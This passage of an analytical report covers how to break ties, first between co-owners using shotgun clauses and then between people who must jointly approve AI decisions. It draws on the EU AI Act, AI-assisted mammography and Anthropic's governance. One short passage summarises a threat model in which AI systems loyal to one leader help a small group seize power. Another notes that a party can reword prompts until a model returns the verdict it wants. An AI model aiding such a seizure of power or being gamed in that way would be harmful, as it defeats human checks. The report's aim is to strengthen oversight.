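Brooks and colleagues tested the theory on 116 students at the University of Alberta. In each of 16 rounds, a computer matched the students in anonymous pairs, and each pair owned an asset in equal shares. The asset had a 75% chance of being worth 150 tokens and a 25% chance of being worth 400. Sole ownership added 100 tokens to its value.

One student in each pair made a single offer at one of six prices. The student could offer to buy the other's half, offer to sell their own, or make a shotgun offer, which let the other student decide who bought. If the other student refused an offer to buy or sell, the pair remained co-owners and lost the extra 100. A shotgun offer always ended shared ownership. The students earned about $17 on average, plus a $5 fee.

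Suppose both students knew that the asset was worth 150. A shotgun offer at 125 would give each of them 125. If the proposer instead offered to buy for 105 and the other student accepted, the proposer would get 145, which is 20 more than from the shotgun offer. The other student would get 105, which is still better than the 75 from refusing. The table shows the results.

| Who knew the value | Asset's value | Proposers who avoided the shotgun offer | Pairs that stayed stuck |
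|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 150 | 94% | 14% |
| Both | 400 | 91% | 16% |
| Only the receiver | 150 | 84% | 24% |
| Only the receiver | 400 | 84% | 51% |
| Only the proposer | 150 | 62% | 26% |
| Only the proposer | 400 | 72% | 39% |

In every case, most proposers avoided the shotgun offer, although the theory predicted that all of them would avoid it. Pairs got stuck most often when an uninformed student made the offer and the asset was valuable. The most common offer in that situation was to buy a half worth 200 for 105, and every informed student who received it refused. Even when both students knew the value, about 15% of pairs stayed stuck, probably because some students rejected offers they thought were unfair.

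In the experiment, a student who received a low offer could only accept or refuse it, whereas a co-owner under a real contract can usually respond by triggering the shotgun clause. That should make low offers less attractive to the person making them. Brooks and colleagues argue that in a longer negotiation an owner would still prefer to make an ordinary offer, because the owner could buy the other out for slightly less than they would pay under the clause. Their experiment tested only single offers.

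An owner can get around a shotgun clause by bidding for its partner, as Carlsberg did with Scottish & Newcastle. The two brewers jointly owned Baltic Beverages Holding, the largest brewer in Russia, under an agreement with such a clause. In 2007 Carlsberg wanted the whole company, but it joined Heineken in bidding for Scottish & Newcastle itself rather than naming a price for the venture. The venture's chair, who also worked for Scottish & Newcastle, said Carlsberg hoped to get the Russian business "on the cheap". Scottish & Newcastle went to arbitration, claiming a breach of the agreement, but accepted the takeover in 2008 after months of costly negotiations.

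### When nobody has to make the offer

A compulsory shotgun sale removes the temptation to use ordinary offers, but someone still has to name the price. Landeo and Spier (2013), in *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships*, tested what happens when the contract doesn't specify who. In their experiment, 36 students played in pairs for 16 rounds. A jointly owned business was worth between 400 and 1,000 tokens, and only one student in each pair knew the exact figure. Ending shared ownership added 200 tokens to the business's value.

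In one version, the informed student had to name a price. In the other, both students decided at the same time whether to make an offer. If both did, a coin toss chose between them, and if neither did, they remained co-owners.

When nobody was assigned to make the offer, 24% of pairs stayed deadlocked. The informed student held back from making an offer in 33% of cases and the uninformed one in 63%. The students were more reluctant than one theoretical solution of the game predicts, in which both hold back about 12% of the time.

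The uninformed students also earned less, an average of 389 tokens compared with 453 when the informed student had to make the offer. Among the pairs that separated, only 10% split the tokens exactly equally, compared with 28% when the informed student had to make the offer. Even in that case, then, informed students apparently didn't always name the fair price, though their uninformed partners earned slightly more than they did on average.

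The study ran only one session of 18 students for each version. The 24% comes from 144 pairings among the same 18 people, who could influence each other. The result is better evidence that an open-ended clause can leave owners stuck than of how often this happens in companies. Partners can avoid the problem by naming the proposer in the contract, or by setting a deadline after which a coin toss decides who has to make the offer.

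### Crain v. Northern

Even when one owner makes an offer, the other might ignore it. In *Crain v. Northern* (Business Court of Texas, 2026), an owner who ignored an offer lost his share of three companies.

Michael Crain and William Northern founded the real estate companies in 2020, and each owned half of every company. Their agreements gave an owner who received a shotgun offer 30 days to choose in writing whether to buy or sell. If he didn't answer, the agreements "conclusively deemed" him to have chosen to sell.

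In July 2024 the two discussed separating but couldn't agree on terms. In August Northern sent Crain a notice naming a price for each company. Crain didn't reply by the deadline or attend a later mediation. Northern sent checks in March 2025, but Crain didn't cash them. In June Crain sued, claiming that Northern had breached his duties to the companies by acquiring a country club and nearby land for himself.

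On January 29, 2026, the court ordered Crain to sell. It held that the clause was clear, that both owners had signed it, and that Crain couldn't let the deadline pass and then avoid the consequences. Crain argued that Northern's price should have included the country club project, but the court found no evidence that the project belonged in the valuation. It also said that Northern's alleged breaches of other terms didn't excuse Crain from answering the notice. Crain had to pay $25,772.50 toward Northern's legal costs.

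The January opinion states that Northern offered $1 million for Crain's half of one company. The amended opinion of February 2, reproduced in FindLaw's *Crain v. Northern*, gives the price as $1,000. The other two prices were $35,000 and $22,000, plus half of one company's cash. The court's reasoning was the same in both opinions. It enforced the procedure without asking whether the prices were generous.

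This is how a shotgun clause should work if the owner who receives the offer can respond to it. Crain had 30 days to buy Northern's half of all three companies for $58,000 and the same share of the cash. If he thought that price was far too low, he could have bought at it. But his lawyers' letters were mostly about his withdrawal from the companies, and an owner who wants to leave may not want to buy. The right to buy protects such an owner only if he can resell the business or bring in someone to run it.

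The court dated the sale to December 19, 2024, when the purchase should have closed, so Crain no longer counted as an owner when he sued on the companies' behalf. *Texas Business Court Quarterly Update* (Crough, Giles and Smith, 2026) reports that the court dismissed those claims in March 2026 for that reason. The owner whom Crain accused of harming the companies now owned them entirely. Partners can guard against this by agreeing that such claims survive a buyout, or by having a neutral person value them before the sale.

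Treating silence as a decision to sell keeps an owner from blocking the process by ignoring the notice. It also favors the owner who sends the notice, particularly if the other owner is ill, abroad or badly advised. A contract could require a second notice, or require an appraiser to review an unanswered offer, but either step would add some delay.

### Does the threat help partners settle?

Defenders of the shotgun clause reply that its main benefit comes from the threat that either owner could force a sale, which gives both a reason to settle first. On this view, the clause may be working well even if nobody triggers it.

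Landeo and Spier show how the threat of a shotgun sale can help owners agree on terms for separating. Suppose a business is worth $400 million in deadlock and $500 million under one owner. Without a clause, an owner would accept anything above $200 million for its half, and the other would pay up to $300 million. They could argue for months over the $100 million in between. With a clause, neither will accept a worse deal than the $250 million it could get from a shotgun sale, provided both have enough money and know what the business is worth. That makes $250 million the obvious price to settle on. The founders of TransPerfect had no such clause, and Elting needed a court to force a sale.

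There is less evidence that the threat saves partnerships. Brooks and colleagues mention that a clause might bring reluctant owners to negotiate and resolve a deadlock without a break-up, but they leave this to future research. In their experiment and in Landeo and Spier's, the owners could only separate or stay deadlocked, so neither could test this possibility.

The threat to trigger a shotgun clause is weakest when the business is worth more with both owners than with one. Suppose it is worth €400 million with both and €300 million with one. A fair shotgun sale would leave each owner with €150 million instead of €200 million. Neither would give up €50 million to win a dispute over a budget or a new office, and each knows this about the other. The clause then has little effect on everyday disagreements, and who has to give way still depends on what happens if they don't agree.

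An owner who is short of money may agree to things just to avoid a buy-sell offer. In the earlier example, B would lose €35 million if A named a price of €65 million, so B has reason to give in on almost any smaller matter to keep A from making the offer. To outsiders, the partners would seem to settle their disputes well. A standard clause also doesn't stop A from accepting B's concessions and triggering the sale later.

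The clause is therefore best suited to two owners with similar resources who already do worse together than either would alone. It can end their deadlock quickly and at a reasonable price, but only by ending shared ownership and leaving one of them to make every decision. Unlike rationed votes, it can't settle repeated disputes between the same partners.

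## People who must jointly approve AI decisions

A shotgun clause works because each owner has a share to sell. Approvers, the people who must consent before an AI system's proposed action or release goes ahead, usually own no part of what the decision affects. If two approvers disagree, neither can buy the other out, so they need a rule that settles the decision while both stay in their jobs.

### The EU's two-person rule

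Few laws so far give two people a veto over the same AI decision. The clearest example is the EU AI Act's rule on remote biometric identification, which means recognizing people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a camera feed with a database. The fifth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 14* bars the organization using such a system from acting on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

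Suppose a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, and two guards must confirm the match. If one confirms it and the other isn't sure, the stadium can't remove the visitor because of the match, and no supervisor has a casting vote to break the split. The guards can still step in for other reasons, such as the visitor starting a fight.

The words "at least two" leave a gap. After a split, the stadium could ask a third guard, and if that guard confirms the match, two people have confirmed it. Nothing in the paragraph expressly forbids this. Suppose each guard confirms one false match in ten and nine true matches in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the stadium needs two confirmations, the number of guards it may ask makes a large difference:

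| Guards it may ask | False matches it can act on | True matches it can act on |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 81% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| 5 | 8.1% | Over 99.9% |

Asking a third person recovers most of the true matches that a strict veto would lose, but it almost triples the number of innocent visitors thrown out. It also gives more power to the stadium, which wants to act and chooses whom to ask next. An organization that takes the veto seriously would have to decide in advance how many people to ask.

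The two people needn't represent different interests either. According to Recital 73, part of the Act's preamble, they can come from the same organization, and one can be the person operating the system. The recital adds that the rule shouldn't cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that automatically recording the two checks in the system's logs could be enough. The rule is more a double check than a division of power, since two guards with the same manager may catch each other's mistakes but won't necessarily resist pressure from that manager.

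In a non-binding guide to human oversight, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), tells organizations to adopt a procedure for the two separate checks. The guide's passages on biometric systems and governance don't cover what to do if the checkers disagree.

The Act also lets governments drop the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, but only where the two-person check is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police forces and border agencies are among the most likely users of these systems, so the exemption could remove the check from many of the cases where a false match does the most harm.

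The duty was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on July 27 postponed it until December 2, 2027, without changing the wording of the two-person rule. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) describes the new timetable for high-risk systems.

### When two readers disagree about a mammogram

Breast-cancer screening offers much better evidence on what happens when two people disagree. In many European programs, two radiologists separately read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a consensus meeting usually decides.

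Hofvind and colleagues (2009) analyzed about a million examinations in Norway's screening program and found that the two readers disagreed on about 5%. Those examinations accounted for almost a quarter of the cancers the program detected. In an Irish study from the same year, Shaw and colleagues found disagreement in only about 1% of examinations. Programs differ in how they record doubt, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

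If recall had required both readers' consent, as action on a biometric match does, the Norwegian screening program would have missed almost a quarter of the cancers it found. A mutual veto suits biometric checks at a stadium better than cancer screening, because wrongly sending a woman home can lead to her death, whereas an unnecessary recall means anxiety and more tests.

The opposite rule is to recall a woman if either reader wants to. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips et al., 2018) compared this rule with arbitration, using a year of data on 805,206 women at 33 English centers. The centers found 7,055 cancers, including 627 that only the second reader had spotted.

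| Who decides on recall | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 4.76% | 6,428 |
| Either reader | 6.19% | At least 7,055 |
| Both readers, with arbitration if they disagree | 4.08% | 7,055 |

Arbitration spared almost 17,000 women a recall compared with the either-reader rule. It recalled fewer women than the first reader alone would have, and found about 10% more cancers. It must have dismissed some real cancers, which is why the middle row is a minimum. Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015) similarly found that sending disputed recalls to a third reader in the Netherlands would have lowered the recall rate without significantly reducing the number of cancers found.

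Fewer studies seem to compare a third reader directly with a consensus meeting. A third reader is quicker and belongs to neither side. A meeting lets the original readers explain what they saw, but a senior colleague may dominate it.

### What changes when one reader is an AI system

Researchers have tried several ways of adding AI to the pair of radiologists. In ScreenTrustCAD, a study at a Stockholm hospital, the AI system acted as an additional reader, and the researchers compared what different pairs of readers would have found. In PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues (2025), radiologists could use a system that marked some examinations as normal and warned them when they were about to dismiss one it rated as suspicious. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, the system's risk score for each examination determined whether one radiologist or two would read it.

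| Study | What the AI system could do | Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD | Send an examination to a consensus meeting | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| PRAIM | Warn a radiologist | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| MASAI | Decide how many people read an examination | 6.4 | 5.0 |

Recalls barely changed in PRAIM, at 37.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 38.3 without. In MASAI they were slightly higher with AI, at 2.1% compared with 1.9% without, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. MASAI's final results, which Gommers and colleagues published in January 2026, cover cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which the first examination may have missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be chance, but the results were enough to show that AI-supported screening was no worse.

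MASAI is the strongest of the three because it assigned women to the two groups at random. In PRAIM the radiologists chose when to use the system, so the examinations in the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't fully correct for.

In all three studies, people made the final decision on recall, and they often overruled the machine. PRAIM's system issued 3,959 warnings about examinations that a radiologist had judged normal. The radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, about 27%, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

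*Human–AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower and colleagues, 2025) reports that, after consensus meetings in Stockholm, 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged were recalled, compared with 4.6% of those whom only the AI system had flagged. Among the women recalled, 3.4% of the first group and 22% of the second had cancer.

The people at the meetings may have picked out the AI system's most convincing cases, but that would only partly explain the low recall rate and the high share of cancers. Multiplying the two rates gives about ten cancers for every 1,000 examinations that only the AI system flagged, against about five for every 1,000 that only one radiologist flagged. A flag from the AI system alone was therefore more likely to lead to a cancer than a flag from one radiologist alone, yet the people at the meetings gave it less weight. The right to refer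 a split decision to others does little good if the people who settle it don't trust whoever objected.

### Anthropic's trust and founders

Companies make larger decisions about AI, such as whether to release a new model. At Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, a trust and the founders divide control. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes classes of shares with very different voting rights.

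| Holder | What it votes on |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| Founder LLC, the founders' holding company | 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the other directors |
| Ordinary shareholders | The remaining 49.9% |
| Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it |

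The trust is supposed to be independent, with members who have no financial stake in Anthropic. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, describes its members as experts in AI and ethics.

This is mostly a division by subject, like the one between Shell and Cosan at Raízen. The trust chooses most of the directors, and the founders decide matters put to a shareholder vote. A mutual veto arises only where Delaware law requires both the board and the shareholders to consent, as it does for most mergers and changes to the company's charter. Releasing a model doesn't require both, and managers make that decision under the board's supervision. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus states that the trust has no authority over strategy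 or daily management. If the trust objects to a release, it can advise the company or replace directors, but it can't veto the release.

The founders' holding company does have a public rule for breaking ties. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their votes are divided in the same proportion as the ordinary shareholders' votes. For example, if 70% of the ordinary votes support a proposal, 70% of the founders' votes do too. When the founders are split, the decision is therefore made by investors who otherwise can't outvote them.

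Seven founders can't tie on a yes-or-no question if all of them vote. If one abstains or leaves, the remaining six can tie, and three of them may have a reason not to compromise. If those three know that investors share their view, they can hold out for the fallback and win. The founders would keep some influence even then, since they own about a tenth of all the shares on Lichtenberg's figures, though each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake.

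The fallback and the founders' special share both end once fewer than three founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that the founders can name ranked successors confidentially, so outsiders can't know who might later cast these votes.

The board has also had a tie rule that favored the founders. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the company's charter in early October gave the chief executive the deciding vote if the directors tied, barring a conflict of interest. The trust was entitled to choose four of the seven directors but had left one seat empty, so it had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. If those three had voted together against the other three, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who is one of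 the founders, could have decided the vote against them. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat. The rule may have changed since, because loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again when it went public.

Smaller bodies can split as well. The trust had four members and an empty fifth seat when the company filed its prospectus, so it could split 2–2 over whom to put on the board. Earlier that month, loops noted that the agreement governing the trust wasn't public. The board's safety and risk committee has two members, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI*, so it can split 1–1. A divided committee would presumably refer the matter to the full board.

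In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) carried a report that Anthropic planned to give its employees special shares that would break ties on some corporate issues. The prospectus describes the employees' votes more vaguely, as covering limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees aren't an independent tiebreaker in a dispute between the founders and the trust, because the founders run their employer.

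Employees and investors can be powerful even without votes. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back four days later after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors. The board had the formal power to dismiss him, but too few people were willing to work under its decision. Most of the directors behind the dismissal then left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*).

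### An AI system with a seat on the board

Some organizations have gone further and given AI a role in settling disagreements between people. In October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board as a voting member. The fund trained it on internal documents, including years of board decisions. IHC, a holding company in Abu Dhabi, had been more cautious in 2024, adding an AI observer to its board without a vote.

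If the other directors split evenly, SKAI's vote works as a casting vote. The Kazakh state owns the whole fund, so SKAI isn't breaking ties between two equal owners. On a board divided evenly between two owners, however, whoever selects such a system's training data, writes its instructions or decides when to replace it with a new version could change the deciding vote without attending a meeting. A system that learned from past decisions may also tend to repeat them, which would help whichever side prefers the status quo.

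A human director who votes in bad faith may be held liable in court, but an AI system has no money or freedom to lose, so any liability has to fall on the people responsible for it. Delaware avoids the problem by requiring every director to be a natural person.

### AI arbitrators and mediators

The American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. Both parties must agree to use it. The system analyzes the claims and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews and can change before issuing the award. Legally, the tiebreaker is still a person, though a reviewer short of time may approve most drafts unchanged. The EU AI Act classes AI systems that help arbitrators apply the law to the facts as high-risk, so the general duty of human oversight in Article 14 will apply to them.

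AI mediators have a longer research record. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works in four steps:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
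2. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might support.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated election picks the winner.
4. The members criticize the winning statement, and the system revises it in the same way.

The experiments involved more than 5,700 people in the UK. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the process. The revised statements reflected the majority's view but also gave weight to the minority's criticism. The human mediators were other participants, not professionals, so the system might not outperform an experienced mediator. The groups also had nothing at stake except the wording of the statements.

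Konya and colleagues (2025) used similar methods in a real conflict. Between April and July 2024, about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders worked on joint statements with the help of language models and a ranking method that favors proposals with support on both sides. At least 84% of participants on each side agreed with the final statements. The participants already wanted peace and would have been easier to bring together than their governments.

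Both projects depended on finding better wording, which may not help two approvers who disagree about whether an AI agent should delete a database. A mediator can still help if the proposal can change, for instance by suggesting that the agent make a backup first.

One advantage of a software mediator is that it can stick exactly to the kind of rule that Hörner and colleagues' model requires, even when breaking the rule would settle the case at hand. But the two sides also have to trust whoever runs the software to keep their secrets, and a company's internal AI system may store every message where managers can read it.

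### Who controls the machine that decides

An AI tiebreaker raises the same questions as the expert panel that OpenAI and Microsoft planned, including who picks it and what evidence it receives. Either side can also consult a copy of the AI in private beforehand, an issue that hardly arises with human tiebreakers.

In the budget example, A pays B €1 million when a neutral director is equally likely to vote either way. If both owners can run the system in advance, they know its answer. A then pays nothing if the answer is yes and €2 million if it is no. Knowing the answer removes the uncertainty that encouraged them to compromise.

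The problem is worse if only A can run the system. A can reword the question until the system approves, and then propose to let the system decide. Language models can give different answers when the same question is worded differently, so enough attempts may produce the answer A wants. A would then have something close to a casting vote, even though the system is not biased toward either side.

Two parties could limit this by agreeing on the wording, fixing the model version and the number of runs, and having an outsider operate the model. They would also need a rule for updates, since developers retire old models within a few years. They should also avoid using a system to settle a dispute about itself. If two executives disagree about whether to release a model, a related model from the same company is a poor choice for breaking the tie, because it may share whatever flaw they are arguing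 about.

### How approvers differ from co-owners

Co-owners can sell their shares and leave, and the price compensates whoever gives up control. An approver can only resign, and the organization then appoints a replacement who may be more agreeable, so threatening to resign may strengthen the other side. Approvers also can't pay for each other's consent, so whoever is happier with the result of a deadlock has more bargaining power.

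They also have less time. The escalation ladder described earlier takes 104 days, whereas an AI agent may be waiting for an answer in the middle of a task. Suppose two approvers handle 200 proposals a day and disagree on 5% of them, about the rate among Norwegian mammogram readers. If each of those ten daily disagreements took 104 days to resolve, more than 1,000 would be open at any time.

Approvers who make many decisions together could find it easier to trade, each giving way on some of them. This is often sensible for co-owners, because they are dividing their own benefits. Trading is more troubling if the approvers are supposed to protect other people. An engineer who accepts a risky action today in return for a colleague's approval tomorrow defeats the purpose of requiring both approvals.

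The two possible mistakes also rarely cost the same. If wrongly acting would do harm *H* and wrongly refusing would do harm *R*, acting makes sense only if the chance that the proposal is sound is greater than

*H*/(*H* + *R*)

For an agent that wants to delete old customer records, *H* might be €9 million and *R* €1 million, which puts the threshold at 90%. If one approver thinks the proposal is 85% likely to be sound and the other thinks 95%, they will split, although both think it is probably fine. If the agent instead wants to close a security hole that attackers are about to exploit, *H* might be €1 million and *R* €9 million. The threshold would then be 10%, and two approvers with the same estimates would both approve. Refusing by default, which is cautious for the deletion, would therefore be reckless for the security fix.

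Approvers may not apply the organization's threshold. If an employer punishes bad approvals but never notices missed opportunities, its approvers learn to refuse. Co-owners, by contrast, bear both kinds of loss themselves.

Finally, co-owners usually have their own staff and figures, while approvers often depend on the AI system for the summary, the options and the recommendation. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

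If two of the most experienced readers worked separately and their mistakes were otherwise unrelated, both would be wrong on about 3% of mammograms with a correct suggestion and about 30% of those with an incorrect one. A second approver adds much less protection when both have seen the same bad advice. The two approvers may also agree to follow it, in which case no tie-breaking device is used.

It would help to give each approver separate evidence and have them record a first opinion before they see the system's recommendation. AESIA's guide suggests building in a mode that makes deliberate errors to test whether people rely on the system too much. Testing both approvers this way would help show whether they rarely disagree because the proposals are good or because neither is checking them.

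## Testing the devices on a split among AI approvers

A device for settling ties between approvers is suitable if it meets four conditions:

1. It ends the tie while the decision still matters.
2. It lets no party win every tie.
3. It lets no party choose the tiebreaker alone.
4. It doesn't reward a party for creating ties.

An invented example can test both the conditions and the devices. A company's AI agent proposes 100 actions a month, such as changing software or deleting records. Two departments, Operations and Security, have two approvers each. A proposal needs three of the four votes, so it can't pass without at least one vote from each department. In a typical month, 80 proposals pass or fail clearly and 20 end in a 2–2 tie between the departments. Operations favors 15 of the tied proposals, and Security favors the other five, which are repairs that would interrupt service.

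### Should a tie simply mean no?

Ending a tie in time may not require anyone to judge the proposal again, because a tie over a dangerous action could count as a no. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any station keeps the rocket on the ground. This view is compatible with the condition because a refusal ends the tie at once, although some refusals will be mistakes.

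*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models a group of well-meaning people who each estimate the value of an action with some random error. If any of them can act alone, the most optimistic one decides, and the group does too many harmful things. Giving each of them a veto leaves the decision to the most pessimistic one, so the group misses too many good things.

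Their model can be applied to the four approvers. Suppose a good proposal is worth 1, a bad one is worth −1, and each approver's estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Each approver then misjudges about 16% of proposals, and the results depend on how many yes votes the company requires.

| Yes votes needed | Good proposals refused | Bad proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
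| 1 | 0.06% | 50% |
| 2 (a tie means yes) | 1.4% | 12% |
| 3 (a tie means no) | 12% | 1.4% |
| 4 (anyone can veto) | 50% | 0.06% |

Approvers from the same department probably share some mistakes, which would change these figures but not the basic trade-off.

In this model, good and bad proposals are equally likely to end in a tie. If 80% of the agent's proposals are good, then so are 80% of the tied ones, or 16 of the 20. Refusing all 20 gives up 16 good proposals to stop four bad ones, which makes sense only if the harm from a bad proposal is more than four times the benefit from a good one. In practice, tied proposals may be riskier than average, which would strengthen the case for refusing them.

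The formulas in *Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985) lead to a general rule for two reviewers. Let *a* be the share of proposals that are good, *x*₁ the gain from a good one and *x*₂ the loss from a bad one. Each reviewer approves a good proposal with probability *p*₁ and a bad one with probability *p*₂. Accepting a single approval is better than requiring both when

*a* *x*₁ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) > (1 − *a*) *x*₂ *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)

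The two rules differ only when the reviewers split, and *p*(1 − *p*) is half the chance of a split. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) found the conditions favoring a single approval more plausible than those favoring two, but they were studying economic projects. If an AI action could cause a disaster, *x*₂ is so large that a split should count as a rejection.

Refusing every tied proposal is harder to defend for routine actions. It also prevents the company from learning how the refused proposals would have turned out. Approving a random sample of low-risk tied proposals would provide that information.

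### Should one side always decide?

The condition that no party should win every tie conflicts with a common view of accountability. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every important AI decision to have an identifiable owner, not a committee, so that someone has to explain it afterwards. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board have likewise suggested that overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. If Operations settled every tie, everyone would know whom to hold responsible, and Operations might also be right more often.

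Accountability requires a named decision-maker for each decision, but it can be a different one each time. A neutral third party or a rotating chair can sign a ruling. A department that knows more about a subject can have the final say on that subject alone. The accountability objection does count against coin flips, because nobody can explain or answer for the result.

The case for keeping power divided is also stronger when AI systems carry out the decisions. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power, even in a democracy. Today even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, but AI systems loyal to one leader could replace these people. Forethought therefore recommends that orders to large groups of military AI systems require approval from several people, and that contracts let both AI companies and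 governments veto particularly dangerous projects.

Forethought is concerned with AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design and cyberattack, but the same logic applies on a smaller scale in a company. Thyssenkrupp's chair could pass a sale with a casting vote but couldn't make employees cooperate with the buyer, and after its staff revolted, OpenAI's board had to take back the chief executive it had dismissed. If AI agents do the work, the losing side's refusal to cooperate matters less, so the right to break ties becomes more valuable.

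*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds a related danger in centralized government AI systems, where fewer people can veto what the system does and leaders can more easily capture its oversight bodies. It also warns that fragmented systems have their own risks, so dividing control isn't enough by itself.

### Joint appointments and deliberate ties

If both departments have to agree on a tiebreaker, they may choose someone weak whom neither fears, or fail to choose anyone. It may also be impossible for the tiebreaker to be fully independent. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who propose outside supervisors for AI companies, concede that these supervisors would depend on the company for access and expertise. Many people qualified for the job have worked for such a company or will do so later.

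Letting one department choose would make these problems worse. A neutral who depends somewhat on both sides is better than one who depends entirely on Operations. If the departments don't agree within a set time, such as two weeks, an outside body can appoint the neutral.

No device fully meets the condition about creating ties, because a side that expects to lose a vote gains from any procedure that gives it another chance. Suppose ten of the 80 clear results are proposals that fail 3–1 because one of Operations' own approvers has doubts. If Operations pressures that approver to vote yes, the ten become ties. Operations can then expect to win five of them if a coin flip decides, but only those it can defend if a neutral judges them on their merits.

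If a tie means no, Operations gains nothing from this tactic, but Security can turn a 3–1 approval into a refusal by pressuring one of the approvers who support the proposal. The realistic aim is therefore to keep the reward for such pressure small.

Punishing departments for ties would be a mistake, because approvers with honest doubts would keep quiet. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Toyota's production lines, where any worker can pull a cord to halt work and nobody may punish them for it. A better precaution is to have each approver vote separately before talking to colleagues, and count only those votes.

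### Who decides the 20 ties

The table shows how many of the 20 ties each department would win in an average month.

| Device | Operations | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Casting vote for Operations | 20 | 0 |
| Casting vote that changes hands every month | 10 | 10 |
| Rationed votes | 10 | 10 |
| Coin flip | 10 | 10 |
| Joint neutral who sides with Operations 60% of the time | 12 | 8 |
| A tie means no | 5 | 15 |

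A fixed casting vote gives Operations control. If a tie means no, Security wins three-quarters of the ties because it opposes proposals more often, even though it has no formal privilege. If Security opposed all 20 proposals, it would win every tie.

The three devices that split the wins 10–10 work differently. With a rotating casting vote, each department wins all 20 ties in its own month and none in the next, so each has reason to hold its proposals until its own month. This favors the department with more proposals that can wait. If Operations can postpone eight of its proposals from each of Security's months, and Security can postpone three of its own from each of Operations' months, Operations wins 25 ties in its month and Security wins 15 in its own.

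Rationing lets each department win more of the ties it cares about. Suppose there are 20 ties a month, each department may call eight of them important, and three are chosen by both. Each department wins the five that only it chose, and a coin decides the other ten. On average, each wins 6.5 of its eight important ties, compared with four if a coin decided everything. But a department that has used up its claims by the 20th can't make one when a dangerous proposal arrives on the 25th. Rationing also favors the department that cares more about a decision, which may not be the one that is right about it.

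When coin flips break the ties, each department wins between 6 and 14 of them in about 96% of months. Coin flips also let through two of the four bad proposals on average.

The neutral's slight lean would be hard to notice at first. In a quarter of all months, even a fair neutral would side with Operations at least 12 times. Over a year, the leaning neutral would side with Operations in about 144 of 240 ties. A fair one would have about one chance in 800 of reaching that number. The count still wouldn't prove bias, because Operations might have had the better arguments. The departments would need an outsider to review a sample of the rulings.

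A buyout gives one department control over far more than the 20 tied proposals. If Security gave up its two seats in return for a larger budget, for example, Operations alone would decide all 100 proposals that month and all 1,200 over the following year, however dangerous the agent's later proposals became.

### An urgent decision

Suppose attackers are breaking into the company's payment system. The agent wants to take it offline, Security agrees, and Operations objects to losing sales. They have 30 minutes to decide. Treating a tie as a no would leave the attackers inside, and an escalation process that takes several days would be too slow.

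A neutral on call could decide in time, but would probably rely heavily on the agent's summary. In an experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts assessed tissue samples with AI advice, some of it wrong. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their first judgment to follow the advice. This corrected 29 mistakes but replaced 38 correct judgments with wrong ones. Time pressure didn't make these harmful changes more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

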